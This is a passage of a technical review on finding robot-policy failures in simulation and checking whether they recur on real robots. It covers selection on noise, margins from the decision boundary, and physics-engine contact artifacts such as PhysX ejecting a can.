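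They also retrained the policy on the same demonstrations, relabeling some with other instructions from the search. On the robot, successes with the first instruction found rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, although that wording was not in the training data, so a policy could learn to follow it. In a separate survey about simulated tasks, 40 people ranked instructions from this search as more human-like than those from two simpler methods. Human-like wording matters because a reproduced failure is of little interest if nobody would give the robot the instruction that causes it.

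### Crashes of a model car

An older experiment with a small car has what the manipulation studies lack, a base failure rate from randomly drawn scenarios. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, tested a policy that uses depth images to steer a one-tenth-scale race car past two other cars. A scenario consists of 20 numbers that determine how the other cars behave. The search draws scenarios from the distribution

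$$p_{\text{failure}}(\phi) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\phi)]_+}$$

where $p_0(\phi)$ is the probability of scenario $\phi$ in ordinary operation, $J(\phi)$ is the cost of the resulting rollout, and $J^*$ is the cost above which a rollout counts as a failure. The bracket is close to zero for failures, so the search returns them roughly in proportion to how likely they are to occur. The further a scenario falls short of failing, the more rarely the search returns it.

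Dawson and colleagues set up some of the predicted failures with physical model cars. They report that the predictions matched real failures, and they show the worst one, in which the car crashed. They don't say how many they tried or how many recurred, so we can't calculate a reproduction rate.

They then ran 20 scenarios drawn from $p_0$ without selecting for failure. The car failed in 5 of them (25%), compared with 4.4% of 1,000 simulated scenarios from the same distribution. With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the real failure rate is 9% to 49%, so the simulator clearly underestimated it. If the true rate is 25%, the lift of any search on this car can't exceed 4. The gap also suggests that a search in this simulator would miss some of the car's real failures, even if every failure it found recurred.

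After the researchers used the predicted failures to repair the policy, it failed in 0.6% of simulated scenarios and 1 of 20 real ones. They call this a fivefold improvement in safety. The simulated improvement is well established, but the drop from 5 failures in 20 physical trials to 1 in 20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

Dawson and colleagues argue that the random noise in their sampling helps the search avoid failures caused only by quirks of the simulator. This is plausible if such failures occupy small regions of the search space, since a noisy search tends to leave them. But testing it would require trying failures from an ordinary optimizer on the same car, and the hardware experiments used only the new method. They tested the grasping tasks only in simulation.

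### Predictions that skip the simulated rollout

Some methods predict a policy's performance in a new situation without simulating it. A search can use these predictions to propose scenarios, so hardware tests of them are relevant here.

Sagar and colleagues, whose method searches a learned map of successes and failures, tested it on a UR5e arm with four objects: bread, a red cube, a milk carton and a Sprite. The method ranked the objects by how likely the policy was to fail with them, and the ranking matched the one observed on the robot. A random ranking would match one time in 24. However, only the bread was new to the method. If its information about the other three already put them in the right order, it only had to place the bread among them, and a random placement would be right one time in four. Sagar and colleagues report neither the number of physical trials nor the failure rates.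 In simulation, they tested 21 new variations for each of four combinations of task and policy, and the predictions were correct between 61% and 80% of the time.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger hardware test. Its system, RoboART, which does not use a physics engine, edits images from ordinary operation with a generative model, for example by changing the lighting or adding distracting objects. An anomaly detector fitted to the policy then measures how unusual the edited images are for that policy, and RoboART converts this into a predicted success rate.

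Majumdar and colleagues compared these predictions with more than 500 physical trials in twelve altered conditions, an average of about 40 trials per condition. Predicted and real success rates differed by less than 0.19 on average. If the real success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25. An error of 0.19 is better than that, but still large for deciding whether a particular condition is dangerous, since a policy predicted to succeed 50% of the time could easily succeed 30% or 70% of the time on the robot.

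When the researchers gathered new training data in conditions that RoboART had predicted to be difficult, the policy's performance improved two- to sevenfold. However, RoboART can only predict failures caused by changes that are visible in an image, so it can't test the effect of a heavier object.

### Retraining as indirect evidence

Zhao and colleagues, who searched over object positions, lighting, colors and camera pose, also ran physical trials, but they did not test the scenes they had found on a robot. They trained a policy further on its own successful rollouts in those scenes, then compared it with the original on a real arm in two ordinary tasks: reaching a bowl in the center of the table and reaching a bowl next to a plate. Each policy had 20 trials per task, and the researchers alternated between policies so that gradual changes in the lab would affect them equally. The original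 policy often moved the gripper to the same wrong places, such as an empty area beside the target bowl. The retrained policy reached the bowl more consistently.

This shows that the search produced useful training data, but not that the failures were real. Training on more varied images and layouts can help a policy even if some of the simulated failures were artifacts. Retraining is better evidence when researchers test the policy on the same case before and after, as they did with the altered plugs and the first instruction the search found. In both cases, the robot failed in the predicted situation before retraining and mostly succeeded in it afterward.

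### Why these results don't give an overall rate

| Study | What the search or prediction varied | Cases tried on hardware | Physical trials | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, plugs | Object shape | 2 altered plugs, selection not explained | 40 per shape | Normal plug failed 10% of the time | 77.5% and 45% failures |
| Goel and colleagues, grasping | Object shape | 2 altered objects, selection not explained | 20 per object | Normal bottle failed 20% of the time, normal screwdriver 10% | 70% and 65% failures |
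| Srikanth and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | 4 instructions, selection not explained | 10 per instruction | Original wording failed 10% of the time | 100%, 20%, 50% and 0% failures |
| Dawson and colleagues | Behavior of other cars | Some predicted failures, number not given | Not given | 25% failures in 20 random scenarios | Failures recurred, no count |
| Sagar and colleagues | Object | 4 objects, 1 of them new | Not given | None | Predicted ranking was correct |
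| Majumdar and colleagues | Visible conditions | 12 conditions | More than 500 in total | Predicted success rates | Average error below 0.19 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Layout, lighting, colors, camera | None of the scenes found | 20 per policy and task | Policy without the extra training | Better performance on ordinary tasks |

Only the first three rows give physical failure rates for individual scenarios from a search. They contain seven candidate failures: four shapes and three instructions that failed at least once in simulation. These involve only three policies, and failures of the same policy may well share a cause, so they provide less information than seven independent cases would.

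The reproduction rate for these seven also depends heavily on the criterion. All seven failed more often on the robot than the matching ordinary case, a rate of 100%. The rate falls to 71% (five of seven) if the difference must be statistically significant (p < 0.05), and to 57% (four of seven) if the robot must fail in more than half of the physical trials. The right criterion depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether an altered plug makes its robot less reliable would count the second case, which raised the failure rate from 10% to 45%, but someone who needs a scenario that reliably triggers the failure would not.

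Selective reporting could matter even more than the criterion. None of these researchers say whether they tried other candidates on hardware and left them out. If a team tried ten shapes and four reproduced, publishing only those four would give a perfect record. There is no evidence that this happened in any of these studies, but the published results can't rule it out. Missing counts can also hide failures to reproduce. For example, Srikanth and colleagues also searched for instructions for the sponge task, but without counts, its physical results could be better or worse than those for the can.

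Combining these results with the 90% reproduction rate from SO-101 Bench would not help, because Hickok did not use a search to find his layouts, and he counted single paired rollouts instead of measuring failure rates.

The seven cases also cover only changes to object shape and to the instruction, both fairly easy to transfer to a real robot. A 3D printer can copy a shape closely, and the instruction can be reused as is. None of the seven depended on a changed friction coefficient, mass, lamp or camera position, which are harder to match and which simulators often get wrong. For the tapered 450-gram mug, the printed objects give some reason to think the taper would matter on a real robot, but no evidence about the effect of the weight.

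## Why searches return marginal failures

A search selects for scenarios that only seem to fail or only just fail, so the failures it returns are not typical of those in its simulator. Some scenarios score badly because of bad luck in a handful of rollouts, which more rollouts can correct. Others are so close to the line between success and failure that a small error in the simulator determines the outcome, and more rollouts in the same simulator can't correct that error.

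### Selection on noise

Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenarios, runs the policy five times in each, and keeps those in which it fails at least four times. Suppose also that the true failure rate is 20% in every scenario, so there is nothing to find. The chance that a given scenario meets the cutoff is

$$5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.0067$$

so the search will keep about seven of them. The policy failed in 81% of the rollouts that the search ran in those seven scenarios, but it will fail in only 20% of new ones.

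If the policy really does fail 80% of the time in ten of the 1,000 scenarios, the search will keep about seven of them, along with about seven others that failed often only by chance. The average failure rate across both groups appears to be 85% but is really 52%. Even with a perfect simulator, half of the physical trials would go to scenarios in which the policy fails no more often than usual.

New rollouts separate the real weaknesses from the lucky finds. If the engineer runs each of the 14 candidates another 20 times, the policy will fail about 16 times on each real weakness and about four times on each lucky find. The chance that it fails ten or more times on a given lucky find is 0.3%. This takes 280 rollouts, compared with 5,000 for the search. The new estimate has to exclude the original five rollouts, because the search selected each scenario based on their results.

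The new rollouts also need new random seeds. A deterministic simulator with the old seed replays the same motion, so the failure recurs every time, even if it is marginal. Many simulators vary from run to run even when the policy's seed is fixed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) traces such variation in a simulated rover to the physics engine, image-processing time, and delays in messages between software components. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found inconsistent outcomes in 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests, depending on the failure criterion. Valle and colleagues cite another driving study in which the figure reached 74% in some configurations.

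Noise does more damage when a search builds on its own best results. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, studied this in MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible behaviors into a grid, keeps the best-scoring solution in each cell, and alters those solutions to create new ones. They used it to find controllers for simulated robots, where a controller's score varied from run to run. A lucky controller keeps its cell until another beats its inflated score. The algorithm also tries so many near-copies of good controllers that some are bound to get lucky. When Flageat and Cully re-ran each controller 512 times on a walking task, they found that a version that only drew controllers at random had produced a better collection. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) uses the term "illusory archive" for a collection that has not been checked by re-running its controllers. The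 searches by Zhao and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues use the same family of algorithms, with scenarios or instructions in place of controllers, so they face the same risk.

The obvious remedy, running every new candidate many times, did surprisingly poorly when Flageat and Cully tested it in a search for solutions rather than failures. It used up the budget and rejected unreliable early solutions that the search could have improved. On their hardest task, it worked much better to run each new solution once, then re-run every solution in the collection once per round and update its average score. Those that had scored well by luck then lost their places. A search for failures could likewise spend few rollouts on new scenarios and many on the ones it keeps.

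The number of re-runs a check needs depends on the system. Valle and colleagues automatically shorten failing tests, accepting a shorter version only if repeated runs still produce the same failure about as often. On one of three circuits for the simulated rover, the shortened tests reproduced the failure 56% of the time when each check used 10 runs, and every time when it used 30. On the other two circuits and in tests of an elevator controller, the number of runs had no statistically significant effect on how often the shortened tests reproduced the failure.

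### Distance from the decision boundary

A failure that recurs when the simulation is re-run is a real property of the simulated robot. Whether the physical robot shares it depends partly on how close the scenario is to the decision boundary, the surface in scenario space that separates success from failure. Because outcomes are random, the boundary can be defined as the scenarios in which the policy fails half the time. If only the mug's weight varies, the boundary is a single weight. Suppose it is 400 grams in simulation, and heavier mugs fall more than half the time.

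On the real robot, the boundary will be somewhere else, because the simulator has the friction, the camera images and the motors slightly wrong. Let $m$ be the candidate's distance inside the simulated failure region, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the simulator's error in placing the boundary, in the same units. The candidate also fails on the robot, in the sense of failing more than half the time, unless the real boundary lies more than $m$ further in. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero, the chance of reproduction is

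$$P(\text{reproduction}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 50% on the boundary, 84% at one standard deviation inside and 98% at two. With an error of 50 grams, a 405-gram mug has a 54% chance of reproducing, a 450-gram mug 84% and a 500-gram mug 98%. The 50 grams don't represent uncertainty about the mug's weight, which a kitchen scale would settle. They express the combined effect of all the simulator's errors as a shift in the weight at which the robot starts to fail.

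A search for the smallest change that makes a policy fail always returns a scenario on the simulated boundary. If the scenario lay any further inside, a slightly smaller change would also cause a failure, and the search would have returned that instead. So $m$ is zero and, under the model, the chance of reproduction is 50%, the lowest for any scenario in the simulated failure region.

The true figure may be lower, because the search also selects for errors in the simulator. Suppose five kinds of change, such as a heavier mug or a dimmer lamp, are equally dangerous on the real robot. Suppose also that the simulator misplaces the failure boundary for each independently, and is as likely to put it too close to the ordinary scenario as too far away. The search picks the closest simulated boundary, which is the one the simulator has moved furthest toward the ordinary scenario. The result reproduces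 only if none of the five simulated boundaries is closer than the real one, which has a probability of $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. This is an extreme case, because real dangers are rarely so evenly matched.

Systematic simulator error can raise or lower the reproduction rate. If the real failure region extends further than the simulated one by an average of $b$, the formula becomes $\Phi((m+b)/s)$. Hickok's simulator probably had a positive $b$ for most layouts, since policies succeeded more often in simulation than on the robot. With $b$ at half a standard deviation, even a candidate on the boundary would reproduce 69% of the time. If the simulator overstates failure, $b$ is negative and the same candidate would reproduce less than half the time.

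Physical tests provide a little evidence for the model. Goel and colleagues tested two altered plugs on the robot. The one that was well past their failure cutoff in simulation was also past it on the robot, but the borderline one was not. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulated failures with safer scenarios by running both on a test track with a real car. Two scenarios that had failed in simulation produced unsafe behavior in five of eight runs, including a collision with the test pedestrian. A scenario that was only marginally safe in simulation also produced a violation, but the clearly safe ones produced none. The model predicts this order, although there were few runs and their results varied a lot. In one scenario, the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 meters.

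Valle and colleagues' shortened tests often reproduced failures more reliably than the originals. This is consistent with the model, because they shortened the run-up to the failure, for example by starting the rover closer to the bend where it left the track. That leaves less time for random differences to build up. The bend stays just as sharp, whereas a search for the smallest change would make it gentler.

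### What different search objectives return

| Objective | Where its candidates tend to lie | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that causes a failure | On the boundary | Finding how little it takes to disturb the policy |
| Success rate closest to 50% | On the boundary | Mapping the limit of safe operation |
| Failures most likely in ordinary use | Just inside the boundary | Estimating risk in service |
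| Lowest success rate | Often deep inside, if there are enough rollouts | Finding severe failures |
| Widest failing region | As far inside as possible | Choosing candidates for hardware |
| Diverse failures | Anywhere in the failure region | Listing distinct weaknesses |

Searching for likely failures usually returns marginal ones. Most ordinary scenarios succeed, so the most likely failures occur in scenarios that differ from them just enough to fail. For example, suppose some property of the scene follows a normal distribution, and the policy fails whenever that property is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The average failing scenario is then only 0.28 standard deviations past the threshold. The search by Dawson and colleagues weights failures by how likely they are, so it should return many marginal cases. This is appropriate for estimating risk, because a deployed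 robot would encounter these failures most often.

Searching for the lowest success rate moves candidates away from the boundary, but it is the most sensitive to noise. With five rollouts per scenario, many scenarios may tie at zero successes, and the score does not show which are deep inside the failure region. The search can also push friction, mass and lighting to the ends of their allowed ranges, where the simulator may be least accurate and the scenario least realistic.

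An objective designed for reproduction would favor the widest failing region. It would score each scenario by the share of its neighbors that also fail, so a single unlucky rollout would count for little and scenarios near the boundary would score poorly. The search by Goel and colleagues partly does this, since it evaluates each shape from many starting poses. The drawbacks are the extra simulation needed to run the neighbors and a bias against narrow failures that are real, such as a finger that hits the mug's handle only at one angle. Favoring wide regions also doesn't protect against an error that affects the whole region, such as an object that is too slippery in every scenario.

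Dawson and colleagues point out that searches for the single worst case tend to find variations of one failure. Their method starts with ordinary scenarios and gradually increases the weight on failure, which gives the search time to spread over several kinds of failure. However, diversity alone doesn't make the individual candidates more reliable. For example, the search by Srikanth and colleagues selected one instruction that caused no failures in simulation or on the robot.

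### The case for searching near the boundary

*ROBOGATE* deliberately sampled near the boundary between success and failure. It tested a pick-and-place task in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, varying eight properties, including friction, mass, object size and the number of obstacles. The first stage spread 10,000 runs with a Franka Panda arm, and another 10,000 with a different arm, evenly over the allowed ranges. It then divided the range of each continuous property into ten intervals and selected those where the Franka arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The second stage placed 10,000 more Franka runs within these narrower ranges, with extra runs for heavy, slippery objects.

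From the Franka runs, *ROBOGATE* fitted a logistic regression for the probability of success, using friction $\mu$, mass $M$ in kilograms, and their product. Setting that probability to 50% gives the boundary

$$\mu^*(M) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419M}{3.691 - 1.400M}$$

Objects with less friction than $\mu^*$ fail more than half the time. The formula gives a $\mu^*$ of 0.43 for a 100-gram object, 0.54 for the 450-gram mug and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. (*ROBOGATE*'s text gives 0.62 for one kilogram, which doesn't match its formula.) Above about 1.4 kilograms, $\mu^*$ exceeds the highest friction tested.

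A fuller model that also uses the other properties has an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.754 with evenly spread runs only. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It isn't clear how much of this small gain came from sampling near the boundary, because *ROBOGATE* reports the same 0.754 for the first stage alone and for an evenly spread sample twice as large.

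*ROBOGATE* included no hardware trials, so nobody knows how far the real boundary is from the fitted one. It plans 500 physical runs to find out. The boundary was also fitted to a scripted controller, not a learned policy. The seven VLAs *ROBOGATE* tested failed in all 68 benchmark scenarios, so there was no boundary between success and failure to map for them.

Still, there is a good argument for this kind of search, because someone deciding which objects a robot may handle needs to know where failures begin, and a scenario deep inside the failure region gives little information about that. A boundary fitted to thousands of runs can be useful even if half of the individual points along it don't reproduce. By the same error model, a scenario at a distance $d$ on the safe side has a $\Phi(d/s)$ chance of being safe on the robot too, meaning that it succeeds more often than not. If the simulator's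 error amounts to 0.1 in friction, an operator who wants to be 98% sure that the 450-gram mug is safe in this sense should require a friction of 0.74 instead of 0.54.

*ROBOGATE*'s operating rules leave no such margin. They allow friction as low as 0.49, where the simulated success rate, averaged over the other properties, crosses 50%. They also allow objects of up to 0.94 kilograms, although the corresponding 50% point for mass is 0.42 kilograms. The confidence interval for the friction limit, 0.450 to 0.545, accounts for the limited number of simulated runs but not for errors in the simulator.

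Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) provide some support for the argument in *Where Success Breaks*. They ran a policy in simulated copies of three real tasks, identified the stage at which each failed rollout broke down, and trained the policy to avoid the actions that led there. On the real robot, with unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds, π0.5's success rate rose from 41% to 72% over 90 rollouts. So knowing where a policy fails in simulation can help on hardware even without checking each failure. But the boundary in this work is a point within a rollout rather than a surface between scenarios. Standard reinforcement learning, which used only the final outcome, reached 68% with the same simulation, so locating the breakdown may have added little.

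### Moving a candidate inward

A boundary search can still supply good candidates for hardware if the engineer first moves them further into the failure region. This takes four steps, all in simulation.

1. **Re-run the candidate.** Run about 20 rollouts with new seeds for both the policy and the simulator, and discard the candidate if the failure rate falls back to that of ordinary scenarios.
2. **Perturb it.** Create about 100 neighboring scenarios by varying the mug's weight, position, friction and other properties at random, and run each once. The variations should be about as large as the simulator's likely errors. (Varying the physics in this way can also serve as a filter for artifacts.)
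3. **Estimate the failing volume.** Calculate the share of neighbors that fail. With 100 rollouts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Multiplying the share by the volume of the sampled region gives the failing volume, but the share is enough to compare candidates if the ranges are the same for all of them.
4. **Move inward.** Take the average of the failing neighbors as the new candidate, and repeat the second and third steps until the share stops rising or the scenario stops being realistic.

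If the boundary is roughly flat and the variations match the simulator's errors, the share of failing neighbors is an estimate of $\Phi(m/s)$, so the engineer doesn't need to know where the boundary is. Suppose the simulated arm always drops mugs heavier than 400 grams and never drops lighter ones, and a search for the smallest change has returned a mug of 405 grams. If the engineer runs 100 rollouts around that weight, with a standard deviation of 50 grams, about 54% fail, and the failing mugs average 442 grams. In a second round of 100 rollouts around 442 grams, 80% fail, and the failing mugs average 459 grams. In a third round of 100 around 459 grams, 88% fail.

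With a real policy, the share of rollouts that fail levels off below 100%, because some succeed even deep inside the failure region. If that region is curved or has several parts, the average of the failing neighbors can land outside it, so the engineer should re-run the final candidate as in the first step. If the share never rises much above one half, the region is probably narrow, and the candidate is not worth robot time unless the failure would be dangerous.

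The original 405-gram mug is still worth keeping. If the robot also drops the 459-gram mug, the engineer can try lighter mugs until the robot stops dropping them, which locates the real boundary. The engineer can then use the gap between the real and simulated boundaries to estimate the simulator's error for the next candidate.

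## Finding failures caused by the physics engine

Physics engines make small errors that shift the boundary between success and failure, but they can also make an object suddenly move as no real object could. These cruder errors can occur in scenarios far from the boundary, so moving a candidate deeper into the failure region doesn't protect against them. Finding them requires examining the simulated physics of the rollout.

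### Optimizers that exploited simulators

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who improve robot controllers by repeatedly altering the best ones and testing the results, met this problem in the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved neural networks in simulation to steer a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimeters across. One network, evolved without simulated noise, turned exactly ninety degrees each time. It circled the simulated room indefinitely and scored highly for avoiding obstacles. On the real robot, the turns varied slightly, so the robot left this path and hit objects on a side where the network could not detect them.

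Too much noise caused a similar problem. Another network, evolved with twice the real amount of noise, drove toward a lamp in simulation only because the noise sometimes pushed both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side. Jakobi and colleagues graded by eye how closely real behavior matched simulated behavior. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 8 out of 10 with realistic noise, 6.2 with none and 6.8 with double.

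Fixing one error can expose another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. After the physicists patched the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

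*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which gives the optimizer a second score for how well the simulation matches reality, calculated from a description of each solution. The optimizer can then avoid solutions that work only in the simulator. A search for failures could similarly penalize scenarios in which objects move in physically impossible ways.

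Such a search is rewarded for exploiting physics errors, as the evolved controllers were. Its score rises whenever the policy fails, so a physics error that ruins a good attempt counts as much as a real weakness in the policy. Errors may even be easier for the search to exploit, because almost any sudden, unphysical motion can spoil a manipulation task, whereas a controller needs an error that improves its performance.

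### How a thin wall throws out a can

Zhou and colleagues, who described the can that flew out of a basket at 22 meters per second, built a tool called SimuGuard to find such events and trace their cause. They define a contact artifact as motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for. Most of their tests used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on the PhysX 5.3.1 engine. The main policy was LingBot-VA, a world action model (a network that predicts future video together with the robot's actions).

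The error that ejects the can develops in five steps:

1. PhysX represents the can and the basket as sets of convex pieces, 22 for the can and 54 for the basket. In the rollout with the can at 22 meters per second, the two pieces that caused the trouble were 21 millimeters apart.
2. To measure the distance between two pieces, PhysX uses GJK, a standard algorithm that closes in on their nearest points through a series of lines and triangles. It discards a triangle as degenerate, meaning too close to a line, if $|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$, where $ab$ and $ac$ are two of its sides in meters. Because this threshold is fixed, it also excludes perfectly ordinary triangles with an area below about 1.7 square centimeters. Small pieces of a thin wall produce such triangles.
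3. Without the triangle, the algorithm stops early and returns points that are not the nearest ones. One of them can lie on the far side of a piece.
4. PhysX then uses the face at that point as the contact surface, so it measures the distance from the wrong side. It reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap. In this rollout, it reported an overlap of 27.5 millimeters between pieces that weren't touching.
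5. The solver, the part of the engine that computes contact forces, pushes the objects apart to remove the whole overlap within one four-millisecond step. The median reported overlap in 99 such events was 21.5 millimeters, and removing that in four milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 meters per second. The simulated can weighs only ten grams and flies out of the basket.

Version 5.4.0 of PhysX lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$, which corresponds to an area of about 0.06 square millimeters. When Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code outside the simulator on recorded positions, the old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, and the new one produced none. The new threshold also didn't change the depth of four contacts in which the objects actually overlapped. However, SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin is built on, still included PhysX 5.3.1 in release 3.0.3, so a recent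 simulator may not contain the fix.

### How SimuGuard detects and replays an artifact

Because the ejection lasts only one physics step, the cameras usually miss it and record only the can's flight afterward. SimuGuard instead records the position, speed and contacts of every object at every physics step, along with the commands to the robot's motors.

It first looks for objects that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, are moving faster than 0.5 meters per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 meters per second in one step. The object must also travel at least four centimeters within 240 milliseconds and either fly freely or stay in violent contact with its container.

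Many harmless events fit this description, such as an object bouncing in a bin after the robot drops it. SimuGuard therefore compares the object's peak speed with the speed it would reach by falling, $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\Delta z$ is the height it dropped. It keeps the event only if the peak speed is more than 1.5 times the falling speed. After a drop of ten centimeters, for example, the object would have to exceed 2.1 meters per second. This comparison raised agreement with human labels from 39 to 58 of 60 rollouts. SimuGuard also discards events in which the robot moved the object indirectly, for example by shoving the basket that contained it.

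To find out whether an artifact determined the outcome, SimuGuard replays the rollout with the recorded motor commands. It has to start from the beginning because PhysX can't exactly restore a saved state once objects touch, so motion resumed from that state drifts by millimeters or centimeters. In one check, replays from the start matched the recordings of all 96 failures bit for bit.

SimuGuard then replays the rollout with one setting changed. The most informative setting was the maximum depenetration velocity, the highest speed at which PhysX may push overlapping objects apart. Zhou and colleagues limited it to one meter per second, for the ejected object only, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it. The replay is identical until the limit takes effect, so the limit must cause any difference in outcome. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 rollouts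 without an artifact, and none of the outcomes changed.

Changing the solver or the can's mass from the first step, rather than later, also turned failures without an artifact into successes, because small differences early in a rollout affect everything after them.

### How many failures the engine caused

LingBot-VA's artifacts were concentrated in five tasks, most of which involve putting an object into a thin-walled container or stacking bowls. The last row of this table leaves out every rollout with an artifact, including successful ones.

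| | Five container tasks | Other 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 260 | 1,800 |
| Failures | 44 (16.9%) | 146 (8.1%) |
| Failures with an artifact | 40 | 12 |
| Failure rate without artifact rollouts | 2.0% | 7.5% |

A failed rollout can contain an artifact that didn't cause the failure. Of the 40 container-task failures with an artifact, 21 became successes when replayed with the short limit, and 32 did when the limit applied to every object until the end of the rollout. The remaining failures are ambiguous because a replay repeats the recorded commands even if the object is in a different place than in the original rollout, whereas a policy would react to the change.

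Correcting the engine shows more clearly which failures it caused. Zhou and colleagues changed the one threshold and ran LingBot-VA again, letting it respond to what happened. It succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of rollouts with an artifact fell from twelve to zero. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks, with 719 successes in 780 rollouts, compared with 721. In a larger test of a second policy, HyVLA, successes on the container tasks rose from 179 to 196 of 200, and rollouts with an artifact fell from 30 to zero.

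RoboTwin's scripted expert failed in the same way. This program reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator and follows a planned motion, so neither poor vision nor poor training can explain its failures. RoboTwin runs the expert before testing a policy and skips any scene in which the expert fails. On the task of placing a can in a basket, it skipped 22 scenes. Sixteen of these contained an artifact, and the expert passed 13 of those 16 on replay with the limit. Although this check removed some of the affected scenes, most of the policy's failures on the five tasks still contained artifacts.

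Artifacts can also produce false successes. On the container tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful rollouts contained an artifact, and 10 of those failed on replay. Sixteen of the 19 were on the can task, where an ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket. A search would discard these scenarios as harmless, so auditing only the failures it finds would miss them. False successes and false failures also partly cancel in the average. Correcting the flagged rollouts by replay flipped 31 outcomes but raised the success rate on the five tasks only from 83.1% to 87.3%.

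The repair also made simulated rankings more like real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared five policies on the container tasks, with 30 attempts each on a real two-armed robot. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings was 0.40 with the original engine and 0.97 with the repaired one. However, the best four policies each succeeded in 20 to 24 of their 30 real attempts, so their order on the robot could easily be due to chance.

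### Other engines, other errors and false alarms

PhysX is more prone to violent ejections than MuJoCo, which removes an overlap gradually over several steps. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions in and around the basket wall, with the can overlapping the wall in most of them. PhysX ejected the can in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. When they made MuJoCo's contacts stiffer, it ejected the can in 42%.

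In tests with policies on MuJoCo, artifacts occurred in 2 of 400 rollouts on the LIBERO benchmark and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa. Though rare, these artifacts can determine whether a rollout succeeds. In one LIBERO rollout, MuJoCo calculated a 243-millimeter overlap between a mug and part of a microwave, although its separate distance calculation showed them 1.4 millimeters apart. The mug shot out of the gripper and the rollout failed.

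In RoboLab, a benchmark that runs on PhysX, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. In one rollout, a power drill hung from a single finger past the edge of the table. Zhou and colleagues flagged a rollout if, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least ten centimeters with them. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 rollouts (3.7%). Of the 20 they checked by eye, ten showed a real error. The lower PhysX threshold doesn't fix these errors, and they haven't found a fix that does.

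The detector for ejections was also much less reliable outside RoboTwin. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of flagged rollouts contained a real artifact, according to one reviewer who checked 100 on each. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on the table and from fruit that initially overlapped its plate. The reviewer found a missed error in only one of 200 unflagged rollouts. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which rollouts a person should look at, but it raises too many false alarms to reject candidates automatically.

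If those precision figures are right, about 4% of rollouts on RoboLab and RoboDojo contained a real ejection. These ejections had little effect on the scores because most of the policies tested there failed most of the time. LingBot-VA's results suggest that artifacts matter more for strong policies. These policies have few failures of their own, so the engine's errors can account for most of the failures a search finds.

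### Whether a search would find these errors

Nobody seems to have measured how often scenario searches find failures caused by contact errors. Zhou and colleagues studied ordinary benchmark scenes rather than scenes found by a search. They note that reinforcement learning agents are known to exploit simulator bugs during training, but this is not evidence about searches for scenarios in which policies fail.

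Their results suggest that a search that rewards failure would also reward artifacts. Across the 50 tasks, LingBot-VA failed in 65% of rollouts with an artifact and in 7% of those without one. It failed about twice as often on the five container tasks as on the rest. Placing a can in a basket had the fifth-highest failure rate, and stacking three bowls had the seventh-highest. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA failed only once in 40 rollouts on these two tasks. A search that favors tasks with high failure rates would therefore use part of its budget on tasks the policy is actually very good at. It would also find other failures, because the four tasks with the highest failure rates had few artifacts.

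A search within one task could be misleading in the same way. When Zhou and colleagues increased the can's weight from 10 to 100 grams, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74% to 96%. A search that varied weight might therefore make the policy look weak with light cans, but at least part of that apparent weakness could come from the engine. In the tests without a robot, PhysX threw out light and heavy cans equally often, but the light ones landed about twice as far away.

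Searches may also create artifact-prone conditions that benchmark designers would usually avoid. A program that moves and reshapes objects can easily make thin parts or place objects inside each other. People make overlapping scenes too. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, objects are partly inside the floor or a table. These objects came to rest before the policy acted, and success rates barely changed.

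A search in a contact-rich task can still find real weaknesses. Inserting a plug depends heavily on contact, and both of the altered plugs that Goel and colleagues tested hampered the real robot as well as the simulated one. But two plugs are too few to show how often such a search finds artifacts instead.

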